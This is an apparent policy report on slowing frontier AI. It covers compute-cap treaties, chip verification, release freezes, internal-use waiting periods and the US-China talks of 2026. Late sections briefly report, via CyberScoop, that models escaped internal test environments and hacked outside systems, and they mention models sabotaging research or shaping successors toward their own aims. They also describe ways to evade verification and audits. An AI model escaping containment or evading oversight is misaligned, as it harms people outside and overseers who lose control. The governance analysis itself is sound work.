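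Many of the G20 leaders did not control all the decisions their pledge covered, but a company's chief executive can order staff to stop a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out their pauses within weeks of the incidents.

The pauses do badly on most of the other conditions. A company could gain a lot by resuming early, and more if its competitors had really stopped. Each pause covered only one kind of training. A company that ended its pause early would face criticism, but its competitors had made no promises they could withdraw in response. The US–China truces had vague terms, but they still gave each side a way to hurt the other within weeks.

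The company also decides when a pause ends, and its competitors have no vote. Anthropic, for example, could rewrite its 2023 pledge just as competition was intensifying.

Embedded evaluators would correct one of these weaknesses if every leading company admitted them, because each company could then learn quickly whether the others had resumed. The companies would still need to have made promises to one another, and the law makes that difficult.

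### What competition law allows

The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A joint promise to delay better AI models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and Anthropic has asked for a "lawful" mechanism.

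A safety motive may not be enough to make an agreement between AI companies to pause legal under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that argued competition makes AI dangerous would face a similar problem. European Union law is more flexible because it exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but the companies would have to show that theirs met the conditions.

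The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing safety research or adopting common tests is usually easier to defend than setting a date for everyone to stop training. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules, so *Pacing the Frontier* carries much less risk than a private pact.

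Congress could remove the antitrust problem by exempting an AI agreement from the Sherman Act, or by ordering every company to pause, which would make an agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants some protection from antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. No one has tested whether it could cover a pause in AI training.

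Leaving the terms to the companies is also risky, because the largest developers could use a joint pause to keep prices high or stop smaller rivals from catching up. Government involvement would reduce that risk, but officials would need a limit they could measure themselves instead of relying on each company's view of when its safeguards were ready.

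## A cap on the compute used to train models

Of the things governments could limit in AI development, training compute would be the easiest for them to measure themselves, because the largest training runs need thousands of expensive chips. The fullest proposal for such a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

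The treaty would start with the United States and China and then bring in as many other countries as possible. It would have no end date. Its drafters think superintelligence built with current methods could lead to human extinction, so they would rather set the limits too low than too high. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### What the draft treaty bans, monitors and leaves alone

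| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run of up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

To get approval for a run in the monitored range, a developer would give the treaty's technical body all its training code and data, plus an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

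The limit is lower for existing models because governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. The lower limit might at least stop people from making those models much stronger.

The draft also regulates the chips, measuring them against Nvidia's H100, which was launched in 2022. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared data centre that inspectors could visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, though some would have to move small clusters into larger buildings. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. That deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own estimates, under which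 the smallest clusters would take until the second year.

The treaty would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers spread a training run over many sites, or produce better AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

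### Why the line is at sixteen chips

The chip limit should make it impractical to complete a banned run on undeclared chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Sixteen of them would then complete

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second.

At that rate they would need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

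Scher and colleagues' own estimate is only two years. They assume that the chips run at 50% of their top speed and use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 compute twice as fast. Few developers would wait even two years for a model that would be out of date by the time it was finished.

The same cluster is a bigger threat to the limit on further training. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, someone who downloaded a model and trained it further on 16 undeclared chips would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The draft allows for a lower chip limit, such as eight H100s, but that would only double the time needed, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

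### Counting chips from the factory

Neither the US nor China is likely to accept a cap without a way to verify that the other is complying. When an interviewer asked the US vice-president, JD Vance, about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his reply as a reason to develop better verification.

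New chips are the easiest part to monitor because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing, packaging and shipping, and confirm that it had arrived in a declared data centre. Any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips.

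Taiwan complicates the plan because China would object to Taiwan signing as a state. The solution suggested in the draft is to copy an existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's chip industry is smaller than Taiwan's but growing, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

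Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), still expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

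A chip could also help confirm its own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the chip would answer signals from servers in known places, signing each answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

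*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for methods that the United States could have working in about a year. These would check whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether the customers buying or renting them are legitimate, and whether those customers are using the chips for something prohibited. Avellar and Grunewald had American export controls in mind but think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

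### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centres the hardest part of the problem. They conclude that satellites can find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more, unless the sites are deliberately concealed. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

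The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin. It comes from one program that searches satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do much better, but a government that tried to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or even more, although Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

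The next table compares detection with the time a site would need to complete a banned run, for caps of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Detection by satellite, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unreliable |
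| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Likely |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Very likely |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the draft treaty's cap in less than two weeks, probably before anyone noticed the building. With a cap this low, satellites are useful mainly for finding large stocks of chips before anyone uses them.

People may be a better source of information about small sites. A secret data centre needs engineers, suppliers and technicians, some of whom may think the project is dangerous. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancel any contract that forbade them from reporting a breach. Inspectors could also interview people who build and maintain data centres.

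If a government suspected a particular site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block any inspection on its own territory.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Inspections under the draft treaty could instead fail for lack of consent, as the WTO's moratorium on digital duties did when its renewal needed everyone's agreement. A government that refused an inspection would look guilty, but that suspicion is a weaker safeguard than giving inspectors a right of entry.

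### Checking what declared chips compute

At a declared site, inspectors would first count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and install cameras and seals. This kind of work is routine in other industries. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Cameras can show that no chips have left the building, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

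Inspectors could tell training from other work partly by looking at the cables. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished model. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Connections within a group would stay fast, but connections to other groups would be just fast enough to carry the model's answers. Each group could then serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code to check this.

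A second method is to keep a log. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would rerun some to see whether they got the same results. They would then add up the chip time they could not check. The data centre would pass if that total was too small for a banned run.

This works better for small data centres than for large ones. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one hour of work by one H100. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 80% of them, the remaining 144,000 are too few for a banned run, although two months' worth would be enough. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of them to rule out such a run in a single month.

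The draft's cap is so low that logs alone could hardly ensure compliance in the biggest data centres. Slow cables would give more assurance there. If inspectors still could not be sure, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stayed off.

### Which methods are ready

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the Safe AI Forum by Chinese and Western scholars, looks at how the US and China could work on these problems together. It discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "This laboratory is acting responsibly" is too vague to verify, but "no training run in this building exceeded 10^24 FLOP in March" is specific enough to check.

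The paper describes three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Most of the methods in other studies fit roughly under these headings:

| Approach | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: people look for themselves | Inspections, cameras, interviews, whistleblowing | Ready wherever governments allow access |
| Proof: the operator demonstrates that a claim is true | Repeating logged jobs, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Repeating jobs needs a data centre that both sides trust; cryptographic proof of training needs research |
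| Infrastructure: equipment records or limits what chips do | Slow cables, recorders on network connections, tamper-proof monitoring on chips | Slow cables need small changes to existing technology; secure chips need years |

Shih and colleagues say only that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they had studied would need years of development, although physical access could often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that chips that reliably meter their own work, and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, still did not exist at the standard a treaty would need.

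Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. Both views can be right, because proving one fact about a computation is much easier than proving what tens of thousands of chips did for three months.

A further difficulty is who makes the monitoring equipment. China would worry that an American chip in its data centres was spying on it, and the United States would worry that a Chinese chip was reporting false results. Two papers try to avoid this problem with designs that don't need a processor both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording the data going in and out of a group of chips, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using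 taps on the network cables. Inspectors would still have to work out from the recordings what the chips had computed.

A cap that started next year would depend mostly on on-site inspectors. It could not depend on developers' reports alone, because self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

### Where to set the cap

A cap acts as a standstill only if it is close to the compute developers already use for their largest training runs. Suppose the largest run so far used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave a fivefold overhang. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the cap would restrain nobody for about a year. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be a rollback, because it is 200 times smaller than the largest run and leading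 developers would have to stop training new models at that scale.

A cap at exactly 2 × 10^26 would at first restrain only the leader. A rival whose largest run had used 2 × 10^25 could still increase the compute it used tenfold. The pause that the 2023 open letter proposed had the same weakness.

Campaigners and researchers disagree widely about where to set the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which include a specific limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and another group would ban them above 10^25. The other two proposals would set the limit at 10^27 but require a licence for runs from 10^25.

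The best argument for a low cap is that it gives other countries time to respond to a violation. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, but suppose it takes 10^27 FLOP and a government secretly uses 100,000 chips. The government would break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within three hours but would need four months to build the dangerous model, and other countries could use those months to find the site and act. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, the government would already have the dangerous model when it broke the cap.

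But a low cap is much harder to police. A violator would need about 32,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year, and satellites could find a site that large unless it was well hidden. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 32, so Scher and colleagues' cap would depend on inspectors finding clusters that fit in one room. It would allow a long response window, though, whereas a breach of a 10^27 cap might leave no time to respond.

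Governments have carried out rollbacks in arms control, although the Uruguay Round's rollback failed. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the main naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and to the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. In both cases the rivals gave up weapons together, whereas in the Uruguay Round, countries that had broken the rules were supposed to remove their barriers without getting anything in return.

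The draft's rollback would be less even-handed than those treaties. Developers would have to stop training large models but could keep running the ones they had. A company that had already trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could sell access to it for years, while a newcomer could never train one with more than 10^24. Uruguay made a similar complaint about illegal trade barriers in 1988. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would keep its better models but could no longer stay ahead by training new ones.

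### What a cap misses

Some developers would try to evade a cap by hiding chips, splitting a training run among small sites, lying to inspectors about their work or moving to a country outside the treaty. Others could make AI more capable without breaking the cap. This is displacement, as when governments turned to subsidies under the G20 pledge.

The most important gap in a compute cap is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, in two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. In a little more than four years, it would match a run of 10^26 FLOP today. The pace may now be faster, since AI models do more of the research. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,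 alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

Governments could lower the cap each year to keep up, but they would also have to lower the limit on undeclared chips. At the same rate, a limit of 16 chips would fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. After three years, inspectors would have to look for single chips. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they think might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

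The draft restricts research to avoid this. Its drafters call the restriction unfortunate but necessary. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and think only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations whose research is close to what the draft forbids. Inspectors could also check monitored training runs for methods that are not on the approved list, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

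This would probably stop large companies from publishing and using better methods. It would be much less effective against a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues admit. The additional activities that a wider promise covers may be the hardest to detect, as with the G20's subsidies.

Research limits would also give governments a reason to watch scientists and decide what they may study. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence controlled by one company or government would be a far greater danger to freedom. That answer will not convince people who think superintelligence is unlikely or decades away, because they see the surveillance as the more immediate threat.

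A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The stronger model answers many questions, and the weaker one learns to give similar answers. This usually takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. The draft counts only the computation that changes a model's weights, so the compute used to generate the answers would not count towards the cap. Inspectors could recognise such answers in the training data for a monitored run, but they would not see the data for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

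Finally, a model can do better if it uses more compute after training. It can reason for longer, try several answers and choose the best, or work alongside many copies of itself. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and a computer program can check each answer. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. A cap on training compute does not cover this improvement, because the model's weights have not changed.

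Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not capable enough for this to bring superintelligence much closer. They also wrote that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Employees of the leading companies warned in July 2026 that this point might be close. If they are right, a training cap needs to be paired with a limit on deployment, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder to verify.

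### Can governments open their data centres safely?

Verification can make a country less secure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. A government has to reveal enough about its weapons to show that it is keeping an agreement, but the same information may help a rival attack it. Sometimes any disclosure that would reassure the rival would also reveal too much to be safe. The two sides then continue to arm, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

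The draft treaty would create this problem in a severe form, because a general could reasonably read its register of chip clusters as a list of targets. Each government would have to tell the technical body where its clusters are, how many chips they contain and how the chips are connected. The technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. The same treaty would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres if they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues even say that one advantage of putting chips in fewer places is that others could disable them more easily.

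Inspections could also reveal commercial and military secrets, because developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any monitored run. The country with the better methods would have more to lose, so the United States might object more strongly than China.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, replies that new tools could make rules on AI credible without making governments or companies reveal their secrets. In principle, a device could confirm that a data centre had not exceeded the cap and reveal nothing else. Scher and colleagues also include simpler protections. Inspectors could not take data from a site, the technical body would log who viewed it, and sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners.

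These answers deal with stolen secrets better than with the risk of attack. No cryptographic method can hide the location of a building that uses as much electricity as a town. This may not matter much for the largest data centres, because foreign intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. A register would reveal more about small and military sites. But if governments exempted military data centres from close inspection, they would leave an obvious place for a secret training run.

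The methods that are ready now reveal the most, because they depend on foreign inspectors having access to the chips. Secure monitoring built into chips would reveal much less, but Scher and colleagues expected it to need two to five more years of development. Governments that wanted a cap soon would therefore have to accept more openness. Waiting for better technology would leave them with many more chips to bring under the cap.

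## A freeze on releasing and using new models

A freeze could cover any of the four main ways to deploy a model, but they differ in how easily outsiders would notice a breach and whether anyone could reverse it.

| Form of deployment | When outsiders would notice a breach | Whether the developer could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The same day | No, because other people have copies |
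| Selling access to the public | The same day | Yes, though customers keep the answers they received |
| Giving access to chosen users | Days or months later, depending on who talks | Yes, with the same exception |
| Using the model inside the company | Perhaps never, without an informant or inspector | Staff can stop using it, but they keep the results of their research |

A ban on publishing weights can work only by deterrence. But a developer that publishes its weights gives its rivals the model, so it gains less of a lead than it would by keeping them private.

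When a company sells access to a model, the weights stay on its servers and it can switch the service off. Anthropic rolled back its public model Fable for a period in 2026, as Brinton notes in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*. But by the time a company withdraws a model, a competitor may already have collected enough answers to train its own model through distillation.

### Anthropic's release pause

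In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models and delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the essay as saying the pause will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which are filters that screen for dangerous requests, such as for help with a cyberattack.

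Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic has launched a new model, but they would find it harder to judge whether the filters had improved enough, because the company decides that itself. The pause also covers only general release, so Anthropic can still give a new model to selected customers and its own staff. The company did limit internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

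### A minimum gap between releases

Competitors could turn such a pause into a mutual promise by agreeing on how often each may release a new model. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a minimum time between a company's frontier releases. Only the first public deployment of a model above an agreed level would count, so companies could still issue minor updates. The first delay might be two weeks, and each release would add another two, up to a maximum of, say, 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would use the extra time for outside safety testing, and could shorten the gaps if someone cheated.

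The post estimates that companies release frontier models every four to six weeks. A minimum gap of two weeks would therefore restrain nobody, just as a high bound tariff does not restrain a country whose applied tariff is low. To slow releases, the two weeks would have to be added to the current gap.

Suppose two equally advanced firms, A and B, each release a model every six weeks. Under the agreement they wait 8 weeks before the next release, then 10, then 12. In 30 weeks each releases three models instead of five. Suppose also that a firm takes $50 million a week in sales from the other while it alone has the newest model. B cheats by releasing after six weeks. A's loss then depends on whether it has a model of its own ready to launch:

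| Agreed gap | B's head start on the agreed date | A's loss if it can launch a week after B | A's loss if it has nothing ready until the agreed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 2 weeks | $50 million | $100 million |
| 10 weeks | 4 weeks | $50 million | $200 million |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | $50 million | $300 million |

B would lose the same amounts if A cheated. If A normally led by three months, the losses would be less even. A six-week head start for B would halve A's lead, while a six-week head start for A would leave B four and a half months behind.

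B cannot hide a public launch, so A would detect it almost immediately. But A can respond quickly only if it has kept developing at its old speed and is holding back a finished model. In that case, the agreement has delayed the public's access without slowing AI development. If A has slowed its research, it has nothing to launch, and its loss from B's cheating is up to six times as large.

The post also argues that the scheme would hardly need governments, because anyone can observe release dates. American competition law makes that doubtful, since a shared launch timetable could count as an agreement to limit output.

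### Why the public may see less of what companies have

A freeze on releases would still let a company's staff use its newest models. Internal use is harder for outsiders to see than a public release, just as a subsidy can be harder to see than a published tariff. Companies could keep competing through private research, much as G20 governments kept subsidising their firms.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen even without a freeze. Before a launch, a company has to build filters, set up secure services with cloud partners and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for tasks its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Patel thinks companies will increasingly expect to make more money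 by reaching superintelligence first than by selling their current models. They may also fear a public backlash if each release threatens more jobs.

Investors, however, press companies to release new products. But even if the delay before release stayed the same, faster progress would widen the gap between released and unreleased models. If models improved twice as fast as before, a three-month delay would hide six months' worth of progress at the old pace.

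Brinton estimated from a METR chart that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so it does not count any earlier use by a smaller group.

Internal use matters most if models speed up the research that produces their successors. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, reviewing performance and staffing data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

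These figures are uncertain. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

If the effect is real, however, what the freeze covers matters a great deal. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. A company that uses it privately for six months makes a year's progress at the old rate. If the company has to wait three months before using the model, it makes nine months' progress in the same six months. If it only has to delay the public release by three months, it still makes the full year's progress.

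Outsiders would have little evidence of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted material.

A model kept inside a company can still cause harm. CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments over the summer, and that some hacked into outside systems.

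Patel would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using the model for at least 90 days. Brinton similarly wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research and development.

The obvious objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company should not trust such a model to build the next one, since that is the most dangerous use. This is convincing if the worry is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, but less so if the worry is misuse. A filter that one determined user in a million can defeat may be too weak for a public launch but adequate inside a company whose employees are not trying to build a weapon. The rule would also give companies a reason to launch before their filters were ready, although Patel wants them to take the time they need.

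### Waiting periods for internal use

A waiting period limits internal use directly. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lotz reports that it applies after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", and that it restricts the model's use only in research meant to make future models more capable.

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. The requirement would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

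Anthropic's own wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes this as a sign of the competitive and investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's computer model to estimate how much such waits would delay two milestones:

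| Length of wait | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from widely varying results. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, a 14-day wait has a far larger estimated effect than Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, because the wait applies again each time a company trains a better model.

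In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went further, suggesting that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. The rule would be a standstill if it applied only to new models, but a rollback if it applied immediately to all models, because researchers would have to give up some they already used.

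A company that had to wait before using its own new models for research could get around the rule by using a competitor's new public model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes waits that cover only internal models from "uniform" ones that also cover outside models. It slightly favors a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, but considers it ideal to combine that limit with a wait. The compute limit would slow research immediately, and the wait would have more effect later.

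Another way around the rule would be to improve a model in many small steps, none of them "significant". A detailed design by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, deals with this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. The procedure would work as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
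2. The developer files the hash with an auditor, which starts the clock.
3. For the next 10 days, possibly rising to 90 in later years, staff may test the checkpoint for safety and continue training it, but may not use it for other work.
4. After that, staff may use that checkpoint more widely.

Training could continue under the freeze, because banning it would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during a training ban and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

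The design's escape clause would let the auditor allow staff to use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident in an emergency. A public body would later confirm or revoke the decision. The clause is narrower than the G20's exception for rescue packages, but anything staff learned about building better models during the emergency would remain useful afterwards.

### Checking which models a company runs

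A filed hash proves which weights a developer registered and when. Staff could still be running an unregistered model, and neither the hash nor a count of chips would reveal it.

Most current proposals therefore rely on the company's own records, checked by an outsider. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all the work their chips do. When staff or customers run a model, the log would identify the user, the model, the chips and the time. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify it. To enforce a waiting period, the auditor could look up who had used the new model and for what.

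Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version of this system could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% despite those incentives. This figure is an estimate and does not come from a trial in a working data centre.

An error of 6% may be acceptable for a limit on how much compute goes to research, but it is a serious problem for a ban on using a particular model. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and hides how it uses 6% of them, or 30,000. If eight chips can run 20 copies of a model at once, the company could run 75,000 copies on forbidden research.

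Companies could also do forbidden work on chips they rent elsewhere, or describe capabilities research as something else. Some customers' contracts prevent the company from keeping transcripts, so auditors could not read what the model did for those customers. Executives might lie, or employees might hide work from them. Dean and Larsen want the summaries to carry legal liability, for example as part of a company's financial disclosures, so that directors have a reason to check them.

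A waiting period concerns only dates, but Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that enforcing one requires the same verified records as enforcing a limit on compute, because a company could run the new model on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

Recorders on network connections, which researchers have proposed for checking a compute cap, might provide a more independent test. Inspectors could put a sample of the recorded questions to the registered model and see whether it gave the same answers. They would need a copy of the weights on a machine that both sides trusted, and the test would miss any chips without a recorder.

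A longer wait would also make it easier to catch a breach in time. Staff can start using a finished model within minutes, so a company that reported every two weeks could use the model throughout a 14-day wait before its next report was due. A 90-day wait would give auditors several reports in which to find the breach in time to stop it.

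## How long a pause between the United States and China could last

The United States and China spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI, but neither government has promised to stop or slow its development. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi first agreed to hold official talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

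The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance reported a broader agreement on AI safety (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but EconoTimes reported that Trump was arguing the same day against global rules that could constrain AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

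None of this is a freeze, because the two governments have not set a limit on training or deployment, or a date from which one would apply. The incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. The military promise to keep humans in command is the kind of restraint that Muhammad Amir preferred to a freeze, because it benefits each country whatever the other does. That makes it easy to keep without inspectors, but neither side could easily tell if the other had broken it.

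### Why neither government wants to pause

On 8 September, Bessent explained the American position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He also said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

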